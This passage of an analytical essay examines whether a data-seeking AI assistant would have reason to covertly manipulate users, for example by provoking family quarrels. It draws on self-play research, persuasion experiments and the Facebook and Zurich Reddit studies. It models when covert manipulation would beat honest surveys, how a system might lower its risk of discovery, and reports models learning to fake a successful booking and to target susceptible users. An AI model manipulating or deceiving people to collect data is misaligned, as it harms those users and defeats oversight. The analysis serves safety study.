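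A stronger reason to want new data is that a simulation can't supply facts that nobody put into it. Suppose, as before, that the assistant thinks the woman from the birthday dinner case is equally likely to be conciliatory or proud. The assistant could simulate a quarrel by picking one at random and working out what she would do. But the outcome would depend on the assistant's pick and not on her, so the expected information gain about her would be zero. If the assistant mistook the simulation for an observation, it would become 90 per cent sure which sort of person she is, as it would after a real quarrel, but it would be right only half the time.

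Generated data can still teach a model a great deal, because not everything worth learning is a fact of this kind. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on no natural data at all. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple language. A computer runs them, and another network, the learner, practises predicting the strings of bytes they output. Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding the generator for strings that were hard to predict, but it could have scored well by adding random bytes, which is the noisy TV problem again. They chose instead to reward learning progress, measured by how much a string would push the learner's parameters further in the direction they have been moving.

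The learner got steadily better at predicting text, images and music as self-play went on, although it had never trained on any of them. It also learned to pick up simple rules, such as adding numbers, from a few examples in its context.

Cowsik and colleagues explain this by separating two things that a model gets from natural data. One is universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, which turns up in almost any data. The other is contingent information, meaning the particular facts of the world that the data came from. They propose that a model's error is

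L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to it and D_u is the amount of universal structure. E is the error that would remain in any case, and the other letters are constants. Self-play increases D_u but leaves D_c where it was. Facts about a particular world, they write, "must ultimately enter through interaction with that world".

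The formula has a consequence for premise 3 that they don't discuss. Suppose the contingent and universal terms are both 0.20, and each halves when its own kind of data quadruples.

| Change in the data | Contingent term | Universal term | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 16 times the universal structure | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 256 times the universal structure | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
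| 16 times as much of both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Once the system has 16 times the universal structure, another sixteenfold increase barely reduces the sum, while the same increase in contingent information reduces it by more than half. So self-play that takes little compute needn't remove a system's reason to get data from people, because facts about the world, including people, could become the main thing it has left to learn.

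This is a lot to conclude from one formula, which Cowsik and colleagues propose as an interpretation of results from models with fewer than 25 million parameters. Self-play might also reduce the need for human data, since a model that learns rules well from a few examples may need to see only a few quarrels to understand the next one. Much contingent information about people is also already in writing. Novels and advice columns cover most of what can go wrong in a family, but they can't contain anything private to a particular family or anything that has changed since they were written.

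### Exercises that a computer can check

*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most self-play with language models concerns code and maths, where automatic checks provide reliable rewards. In a well-known example, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets and solves coding problems. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then works out the output from the program and the input, or finds an input that makes the program produce a given output. In a third type of task, it reconstructs a program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

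The model gets a reward of 1 for solving a problem correctly. For setting a problem, it gets 1 minus its own success rate on that problem, so a problem it solves one time in four gives a reward of 0.75. It gets no reward for setting a problem it always or never solves. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single trivial program that returns its input.

Self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's combined score for coding and maths from 40.2 to 50.4. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the self-play used only coding tasks. The combined score was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated maths problems. Self-play helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less than curated problems did, raising its score from 16.0 to 19.2 rather than 20.5.

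"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The models had already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code before self-play began. During self-play, they could also run their programs in Python to check what the programs did, and there is no equivalent for people. Zhao and colleagues even had to exclude programs with random results, because they are hard to check. They ran each program twice and rejected it if the outputs differed, a test that a person would often fail.

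Other researchers have extended the approach to games and agents, as *LongZero* (2026) reports. The largest of these experiments considered here is *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with up to 30 billion parameters. A model writes whole interactive games as code, with a hint for each, and then plays them. Part of its reward for designing a game is how much better it plays with the hint than without it. If the hint makes no difference, the game is probably too easy or too hard. The rest of the reward favours games that the model wins about half the time.

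In each round, the designer reads human-written passages from a collection of 10,000 documents on maths and 5,000 on science, and has a memory of earlier games. Liu and colleagues removed these aids one at a time and compared the results on eight tests of maths, science, coding and reasoning.

| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 50.2 |
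| Games written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the human documents | 53.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

Without the documents, the designer at one stage wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By Liu and colleagues' measure of variety, 100 of its games counted as about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had the documents. This looks like model collapse, but the cause is different because the designer was following a reward, not imitating earlier output.

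Removing the documents reduced SPADE's gain of 8.1 points by 4.8, so even a model that sets its own exercises benefits a lot from text that people wrote. But SPADE used only 15,000 documents, which were ordinary maths and science texts that already existed. It is therefore much stronger evidence that human data are worth having than that a system needs new human data.

A version of SPADE for software tools comes a little closer to dealing with people. The designer invents a set of tools and a user who gives three to five instructions in sequence, each with a check on whether the model has carried it out. The largest model gained 13.9 points on a test whose tasks closely resemble this pattern, but only 3.6 on a test of conversational agents in retail, airline and telecom settings. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each test's structure matches the training. Inventing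 a customer whose requests a program can check is easy, but it would be much harder to simulate a sister who says she is fine when she isn't, and to check that the simulation is accurate.

Such exercises can also be expensive. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major AI companies have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. A system comparing sources of data would have to count that cost too, or at least the part that affected its own goals.

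### Advice that has no answer key

When the woman asks whether to ring her brother, no program can check the answer. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) applies self-play to open-ended tasks like this, where human preference decides what counts as a good answer. A challenger model writes tasks that are hard to answer well, a solver model answers them, and a judge model scores the answers. If the judge is fixed, the solver can only learn to satisfy preferences the judge already has, and it stops improving once the judge can no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones.

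Chu and colleagues therefore train the judge as well, using pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. For example, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer the tasks. An answer the models assemble from solutions to smaller questions should beat one the solver writes in a single attempt.

On three tests of open-ended writing and advice, the average score rose from 9.6 to 20.8 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 13.2 to 23.4 for one with 8 billion. The largest gain was the smaller model's rise from 6.2 to 28.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which includes requests for personal advice.

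This is the best evidence here that self-play can work in human affairs, but people had already contributed to the result. The judge began as a reward model trained on preference data that people and AI had curated together. When Chu and colleagues kept that judge fixed, the smaller model still reached 16.4. So the preferences the judge had learned before self-play began were enough to produce about 60 per cent of the model's improvement.

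The evidence that the judge later learned what people prefer is also indirect. Chu and colleagues asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, whether the assembled answers, which should have been better, really were. It favoured them only 21 per cent of the time in the first round, though this later rose to between 70 and 80 per cent. AlpacaEval also uses an automatic judge. The scores show that the models got better at writing advice that other models rate highly, but not whether any of it would have helped a family.

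Self-play can therefore replace much of the human work of setting and answering problems in maths, coding and games. In open-ended tasks it can produce plenty of practice, but the standard of what people want still has to come from people at some point. That standard may be easy to acquire, since a developer can pay people to rank pairs of answers and then reuse the rankings. But the developer can't learn from a ranking what happened after the woman took the advice. That information is private and recent, and the only sources are the people involved and whatever records they leave. Premise 3 is most plausible for information of this kind.

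### The hope that AI would find people interesting

The claim that people are a valuable source of data also supports a more optimistic argument. Musk hopes that a maximally curious AI would keep people around because they are interesting. In remarks that Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, Musk says he prefers making an AI curious to programming morality into it, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

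Schmidhuber, who proposed compression progress, has taken a similar view, summarised by the headline of a 2017 interview in The Hindu: *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. In a remark quoted on organism.earth, he says one reason is that AI scientists will want to know how they emerged from human civilisation.

Elsewhere, Schmidhuber expects AIs to be less interested in people. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicts that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in each other, just as politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he adds that space offers suitably designed robots far more resources than the Earth's biosphere does. The two views are compatible if AI systems study their origins for a while and then move on. He doesn't think this lack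 of interest would put people in danger, pointing out that humans are smarter than ants but don't kill all the ants.

This hope and the worry about manipulation both depend on people being informative. An AI with nothing to learn from people would have no reason to keep them around for data or to manipulate them for it, though it might still harm them for other reasons. The hope also requires that the best way to learn from people is to let them flourish.

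Alexander doubts this step. Being more interesting than rocks is a low standard, and he asks whether people would also be more interesting than sentient lizard-people the AI could create instead. A curious AI might also care about the wrong aspect of people. If fingerprints were the most complex thing about them, it might grow a trillion human fingers in vats.

Yudkowsky and Soares object on grounds of efficiency. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because "happy, healthy, free humans" are not an efficient means of producing truths. In another page, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they respond to the suggestion that an AI would value people for their diversity of views. They argue that even if diversity helps, a superintelligence could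 design a far more diverse range of AI minds that used less energy. They compare this with chess, where a human and an AI together now play worse than the AI alone.

How much these objections weaken premise 3 depends on what the system is trying to learn. If it is seeking truths or new perspectives in general, people are one source among many, and probably one that takes a lot of resources to use. But an assistant that has to advise families needs to understand particular people, and no mind it designed could tell it, for example, what the woman's brother meant by his last message.

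Where people remain the best source of data, the efficiency objection supports the worry about manipulation. Suppose the woman and her brother quarrel twice a year when left alone, but a remark from the assistant could start a quarrel every month. An assistant that wanted accounts of quarrels could then collect six times as many from her, if the quarrels it caused were as useful for training as the others. People left alone produce data at their own pace and on subjects they choose, so an efficient collector would have reason to interfere with both.

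Developers may also be unable to produce the kind of curiosity that Musk's plan requires. Alexander imagines an AI that behaves well in every test of its curiosity but turns out to care only about things that already exist. It might forbid people to have children, since new people would complicate matters. Another might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and empty the solar system to make this easier. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an example from Musk's own company, xAI, whose model Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after developers instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

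The same uncertainty weakens the argument for manipulation. If nobody can predict what would interest a supposedly curious AI, nobody can be confident that it would be interested in people, let alone their family quarrels. An assistant that wants data to give better advice is easier to predict, because its task determines which data are useful.

### How long the interest would last

Scientists have sometimes set up colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but Alexander observes that they went back to other experiments once they had found out. He expects a curious AI to treat human flourishing in much the same way, and to run simulations of people once it has learned the general principles.

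A simulation can replace people once it is accurate enough. Suppose the assistant wants to know what share of its users call first after a family quarrel, and the true share is close to half. An estimate based on n real users will typically be off by about 0.5/√n. If the simulation is biased, simulating more users won't correct the bias. Setting the two errors equal gives the number of real users needed to match the simulation's accuracy.

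| Bias of the simulation | Real users needed for an equally good estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 percentage points | 25 |
| 5 percentage points | 100 |
| 1 percentage point | 2,500 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 250,000 |

Each tenfold improvement in the simulation multiplies the number of people it can replace by 100. If a system models people well, getting data from most of them would therefore soon not be worth the trouble, at least for questions like this one.

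However, the assistant can discover the bias only by comparing the simulation's results with what real people do. In *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?*, the blogger damianreloaded101 argues that an AI might value people mainly because they keep doing things its models don't predict. This shows the AI where its models are wrong, which data from the models themselves can't do. The post is a personal statement without experiments behind it, and the blogger concedes that this reason grows weaker as simulation improves.

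Checking a simulation would rarely require manipulation. If the assistant counts a discrepancy of twice the typical error as a sign of bias, it would need about 400 users to detect a bias of 5 percentage points and about 10,000 to detect a bias of 1 point. An assistant with millions of users could easily find 10,000 who had quarrelled with their families without its influence. It would have more reason to interfere if it needed to check a prediction about a rare event, or about what people would do in a situation that had never arisen.

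People also change, so a simulation of them would gradually become less accurate. The assistant would have to keep observing people to update it, though this would take far less data than building it did.

Once a system had learned most of what it could about people from their ordinary lives, it could find something new either by studying something else or by making those lives more unusual. An AI that was curious about everything could study the rest of the universe, but an assistant whose designers had tied its search for data to helping families would not have that option. The penalty that keeps it on useful subjects would also discourage it from turning away from people.

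## Why manipulate people instead of asking, paying or watching them

A system that needs data only people can supply can collect it honestly by watching what people do, asking them questions, or paying them to take part in a study. Premise 4 holds only if manipulation works better than these methods for at least some data, even after accounting for its drawbacks. Premise 5 holds only if nothing else, such as trained honesty, outweighs that advantage. Researchers who study people face a similar choice, and there are detailed records of two cases in which they covertly influenced people to get data.

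### What counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and two colleagues) describes manipulation by AI in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has intent if it makes sense to describe it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The paper offers no final definition, because philosophers disagree about which of the four manipulation requires, but it treats covertness as a likely requirement. It calls an attempt to influence someone persuasion if she knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows but doesn't agree.

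If the assistant openly asks the woman from the birthday dinner case whether her family has ever fallen out over something small, few people would call it manipulation. The assistant may have both an incentive and an intent to get her talking, but she can see the question and ignore it. She may not know, though, that her answer will become training data. People can be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how developers train it, or even that it exists, and the paper leaves open which kinds of ignorance make an influence covert. If not knowing about the training were enough, a great many conversations with chat assistants would count as covert.

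Paying people to describe a recent quarrel is not manipulation if they know what the developer will do with their answers. Whether a study that hides its purpose is manipulative is more disputed. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists who study misinformation, note that researchers sometimes disguise the exact purpose at the start and explain it afterwards, according to Swissinfo. Participants have agreed to take part, but not to the influence that the researchers are testing.

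An unannounced test of two page designs is a borderline case of manipulation. The developer might show half of its users a page that invites them to "talk something over" and the other half the old page, then count how many in each group bring up their families. Users can see the invitation, though they don't know about the test. The test would be more troubling if one page relied on users' inertia, for example by sharing family conversations with the developer unless users found the setting and changed it. Carroll, Chan and their colleagues discuss organ donor forms, which register far more donors when donation is the default. Some people see this as manipulation for a good end, while others think that bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm.

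The provoked quarrel is the clearest case of manipulation. The assistant benefits from it, the woman doesn't know why it made the remark, and she suffers for it. The main dispute is about intent. Henry Ashton, a co-author of the paper, proposes that a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. An assistant that planned the remark meets all four conditions, but one that makes such remarks out of a habit acquired in training may foresee nothing. Some philosophers would then say it hasn't manipulated her, though others require only that a manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it.

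The definition of harm is also disputed. Under one definition the paper discusses, an action harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. If the quarrel brought the woman closer to her brother, the remark would not have harmed her overall. It would still be manipulation as defined here, because the assistant covertly influenced her to get a result.

### What each method costs and what it can find out

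The methods differ in what they cost and in the kind of data they produce.

| Method | Main cost | Best suited to | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching | Waiting | Ordinary behaviour | What matters may rarely happen |
| Asking | Users' patience | Facts and opinions that people can report | Guarded or mistaken answers |
| Paying | Money | Planned comparisons | People act differently in a study |
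| Unannounced testing | Engineering time | Effects of small changes | Complaints about consent |
| Provoking | Planning and concealment | Reactions that people can't produce on request | Harm, discovery and distorted data |

Paying people is cheap by the standards of AI development. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 6,923 people about £12 an hour to take part in 18,978 conversations. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes in most of their experiments, so a typical one cost about £2.80 in participants' time. At that rate, a million conversations would cost £2.8 million, far less than the $1 billion a year that major AI companies have reportedly considered spending on training environments.

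Researchers can get data about influencing people from participants who have agreed to take part, and this data can be valuable for training. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers in one such study work, does not let them share most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects to train more persuasive models.

Some data can't be obtained by paying people, however. People may behave differently when they know someone is observing them, and some reactions depend on surprise. The woman can say what she thinks she would do if her brother left her out, but she can't decide to feel hurt so that the assistant can see what she does next. If the assistant warns her that its next remark will be a test, the warning may change her response.

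People can consent to a study even if some of its details are hidden from them. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent but didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A developer could invite users to join a programme of occasional tests, tell them which subjects the tests might touch on, and explain each test afterwards. Participants might still behave a little differently from everyone else. But the programme would get much of the benefit of covertness at a lower risk, so manipulation would have to improve on the programme as well as on a plain questionnaire.

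### Facebook's mood experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users in an experiment to see whether they would pick up moods from their friends' posts (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

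When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. Kramer and colleagues argue that even effects this small matter because, across Facebook, they could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

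Asking users could hardly have answered this question, since few people could say whether a friend's cheerful post had changed one word in a thousand of their own. But the intervention also reduced the amount of data. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words than their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer.

Kramer and colleagues present the study as one of the tests that Facebook continually ran on its ranking system, but it caused an outcry within days of publication. They treated users' acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, identifies the main complaints as the lack of any consent beyond the terms of service and the lack of outside ethical review.

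In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. A British regulator also made inquiries, and a Facebook spokesman acknowledged that people were upset (*Facebook probed by Britain over mood experiment*, 2014). That October, the company said it should have done the study differently and announced new research guidelines (Netimperative, *Facebook sorry for psychological social experiments*, 2014). Facebook suffered some embarrassment and changed its procedures, but it kept its users and its data.

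### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know how persuasive AI is among people who don't know they are being studied. They ran their study on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a symbol called a delta to a comment that changes their view. The anonymous team's draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), says that earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed, which may have biased the results.

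Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's accounts commented on 1,061 posts. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. Some models saw only the post. Others also received a profile of its author. Another model inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics for this profile from their last 100 posts and comments. A third group had been trained on comments that had earned deltas.

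| Who wrote the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta |
| --- | --- |
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18.0% |
| AI with only the post | 16.8% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Human users | 2.7% |

The profiles were among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, yet they added only 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The comparison with humans is also less clear than it looks, because the team discarded posts that people later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061, and because each AI comment was chosen from 16 candidates before anyone saw it. The Decoder, a technology news site, counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas over the whole experiment, a rate of 7.7 per cent. The two counts probably cover different sets of comments.

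The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and announced it in April 2025. According to their announcement, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also say the researchers switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without first consulting the ethics commission.

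The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

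There were other ways to study the subject. The moderators had helped more than a dozen academic teams, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's first report. However, an archive can't show whether a new comment would have changed somebody's mind. The moderators also say they would have refused permission for this experiment, and covert methods are most tempting when people would say no if asked.

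### When covertness spoils the data

Manipulating people covertly can also produce worse data. A quarrel that starts because the woman misunderstands her brother may end as soon as he explains the seating plan. An assistant trained on many such quarrels could learn how families clear up misunderstandings and then give poor advice about disputes over money or care for a parent. Provoking more quarrels in the same way would not correct this.

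How serious this problem is depends on what the researcher wants to know. Facebook's researchers were studying the effect of a change to the feed, so they needed behaviour caused by that change. Such data is less useful for learning how people behave when nobody interferes. Interventions can reveal causes that observation can't, but experiments with willing participants can do this too.

If people discover the manipulation, the quality of later data may fall. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asking whether people on the forum will trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. One reader commented that if AI posts became common, nothing they read online would change their mind. People this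 wary give less useful data to everyone, including researchers who ask permission. A system that counted only its own losses would overlook most of this harm.

### How persuasive AI has become

Manipulation also requires the ability to influence people, and the evidence that AI systems have this ability has become much stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a British policy position, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, whom the researchers paid to prepare and rewarded for success. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters.

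Forty-three of these debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The limits cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

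The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

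These effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, a median of 10 months after most of the attitude conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (indistinguishable from zero). About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. One conversation can change what people do immediately afterwards, but there is no evidence here that it changes their behaviour for months. It is not known whether repeated conversations would.

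Earlier work also suggests that AI can change beliefs. A 2024 paper in Science found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20 per cent on average. The journal has since issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in the data, as Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports. The researchers say a reanalysis supports the findings, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced them twice.

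Persuasion matters less for premise 4 than it might seem. In these experiments, the AI argued for an assigned position, mostly with facts, to people who had agreed to take part. An assistant trying to start a revealing quarrel has to get people to do something informative, and it can't cite many facts about why someone's brother chose a seating plan. A short-lived effect might be enough to start one argument, but weeks of useful conversation might require repeated interventions, each of which risks discovery.

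The same ability would make honest methods easier. An AI that can persuade strangers to give up part of a bonus can probably also persuade some users to join a study or answer a personal question. Greater persuasive skill is therefore evidence that manipulation is possible, but it doesn't show that manipulation would be better than asking.

### The price of discovery

To the earlier assistant that can tell the brother's mood from a message, a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 30, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth 40. Suppose a survey with consent provides the 80 per cent signal, but running it takes 5 off that value. A covert intervention provides the 90 per cent signal with no such deduction, but carries a 10 per cent risk of discovery, which would lose the assistant an amount L. The survey is then worth 30 − 5 = 25 and the covert intervention 40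 − 0.1L, so the covert intervention is worth more only if L is below 150.

These figures are invented, but varying them shows what matters.

| Change to the example | Survey | Covert intervention | Covert route wins if L is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25 | 40 − 0.1L | 150 |
| Discovery also makes the data unusable | 25 | 36 − 0.1L | 110 |
| The survey is 85% accurate | 30 | 40 − 0.1L | 100 |
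| The risk of discovery is 50% | 25 | 40 − 0.5L | 30 |
| The risk of discovery is 1% | 25 | 40 − 0.01L | 1,500 |
| Provocation makes the covert signal only 75% accurate | 25 | 25 − 0.1L | never |

The Zurich researchers came close to the case in the second row, because they decided not to publish their results after the experiment became known. The last row matters most for premise 4. If provoking people distorts their behaviour enough, covert manipulation has no advantage even when discovery is very unlikely. Manipulation is most likely to be worthwhile when people would refuse to help or can't react naturally on request, and when provoked behaviour still answers the question.

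**Detection.** In four months, no user of the forum raised a concern that AI had written the Zurich team's comments, according to the draft report. But Administrata reports that Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the account holders. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit later improved its detection tools. One discovery can therefore make the next more likely.

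The public learned of both experiments because the researchers disclosed them. An AI that only wanted training data would have no reason to disclose its own. But its developer would usually have a record of every conversation and could search for remarks that tend to precede quarrels. Asking users whether they were influenced is less reliable because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out, people may not understand what a system is doing, and the question itself can lead them to report an influence that wasn't there.

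A very capable system might reduce the risk of discovery by making remarks that look innocent even to someone reading the records. If that risk were 0.1 per cent, the loss from discovery would have to reach 15,000 to deter it. But a more capable system should also learn more from an honest survey, which reduces the advantage of manipulation, so greater capability doesn't always favour manipulation.

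Suppose the only penalty for discovery is that the woman never gives the assistant any more data. Each later survey is worth 25, so losing six would equal the break-even loss of 150. If the assistant expects more than six further surveys, it does better to ask her now and keep her trust. If it knows when their dealings will end, it does best to ask until five rounds remain and then switch to covert methods, because the remaining surveys are then worth less than 150. An assistant that expected its developer to replace it soon might reason the same way, unless it also cared about the trust its successor would need.

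Having many users makes discovery more likely. If each user has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the manipulation, the chance that at least one of 50 users does so is over 99 per cent. If a single discovery makes everyone stop supplying data, the loss of even one later survey from each user (25) is larger than the gain from covert manipulation (15). The prospect of losing data would be a weaker deterrent for a system that had already learned most of what it needed from people, or could simulate them well enough to do without their cooperation.

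**Trained honesty.** The calculation counts the woman's distress and damage to the developer's reputation only if they matter to the system, either directly or because they affect its other goals. If the assistant counts the distress as a loss of 20, the covert route is worth at most 20, which is less than the survey, even if nobody could find out. An assistant with flawed values might give the distress no weight.

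Developers could also train a system to dislike deceiving people. If this dislike acts as a penalty of 15 per deception, it outweighs the covert intervention's advantage in the original example. But if the same signals became ten times as valuable, the survey would be worth 295 and the covert intervention 400 before any loss from discovery, so a penalty of 15 would no longer be enough. An absolute rule against deception would avoid this problem, as long as the system applied it to everything that ought to count as deception.

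Deciding what counts as manipulation is difficult because a true statement can mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who tells a traveller about real, recent plane crashes to keep the traveller off a plane. The assistant's remark about the brother could work the same way. He may really have seated his sister at the far end of the table, and an assistant trained only to avoid false statements could mention this to make her doubt him. A more capable assistant would find such remarks more easily, so the training would have to cover the impression a remark is meant to create as well as its literal truth.

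Even a system that cares about consent depends on what people tell it. 404 Media reports that the Zurich team, in its prompt for building profiles of Reddit users, told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The users had not consented. A more capable system might have doubted the claim, but it would have had a reason to check only if it cared whether the claim was true.

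## What has been observed in systems that learn from people

Researchers and companies have trained many systems on people's reactions, real or simulated, and some of these systems learned to influence the people involved. Most were rewarded for clicks or approval, so they test only parts of the argument. A few were rewarded for learning about people, which is closer to the situation the argument describes.

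### Recommenders that change tastes

Some of the earlier evidence comes from simulated recommender systems. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a recommender on a simple simulated media platform using Q-learning, the algorithm that sometimes took the shortcut in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. The recommender learned to choose items that changed what its simulated users liked. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this user tampering and argue that remedies for similar problems would not work against it.

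Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to catch changes in users' preferences before a recommender was deployed. They used a model of users' choices to estimate the preferences a new recommender would leave people with, then compared these with preferences they regarded as safe, such as the ones users started with. In simulation, penalizing recommenders for shifting users away from the safe preferences kept users' preferences much closer to them. They hoped to apply the method to real data, but nobody can observe a preference directly, so they could check the model only by whether it predicted what users did.

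Evidence from real platforms also leaves it unclear whether a system has learned users' tastes or changed them. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender in live use that is trained by reinforcement learning on users' reactions. In a live comparison, this training increased the time people spent in the app by 0.299 per cent and the time they spent watching by 0.610 per cent. Users may have watched more for either reason, and the figures would look the same.

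The simulations support premise 2, since a learner gained by changing people and not just by observing them. But these recommenders gained because people became easier to please, and no part of the recommenders' reward depended on learning something new.

### Approval from susceptible users

Williams and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on manipulation by language models that learn from users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users in four kinds of conversation. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated.

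| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had gone through |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

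The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, without any deliberate search for it. The model's replies varied at random, and training reinforced the variants that got better ratings. The advice conversations most resemble the birthday dinner case, because the model gained by changing what a user did between messages. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, since the simulated users who took the harmful step always had a good time.

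In a further version of the therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to give such replies to those users and to treat everyone else properly. If, for illustration, encouraging a harmful plan raised the rating by 0.6 points with a susceptible user and lowered it by 0.6 with anyone else, encouraging everybody would change the average rating by −0.576, while encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.012. Even this tiny gain can still affect what the model learns if it has some way of telling users apart. Here the users' background descriptions hinted that some were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints.

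A system that sought data could have a similar reason to look for users whose reactions were informative. These might be people whose families were already under strain.

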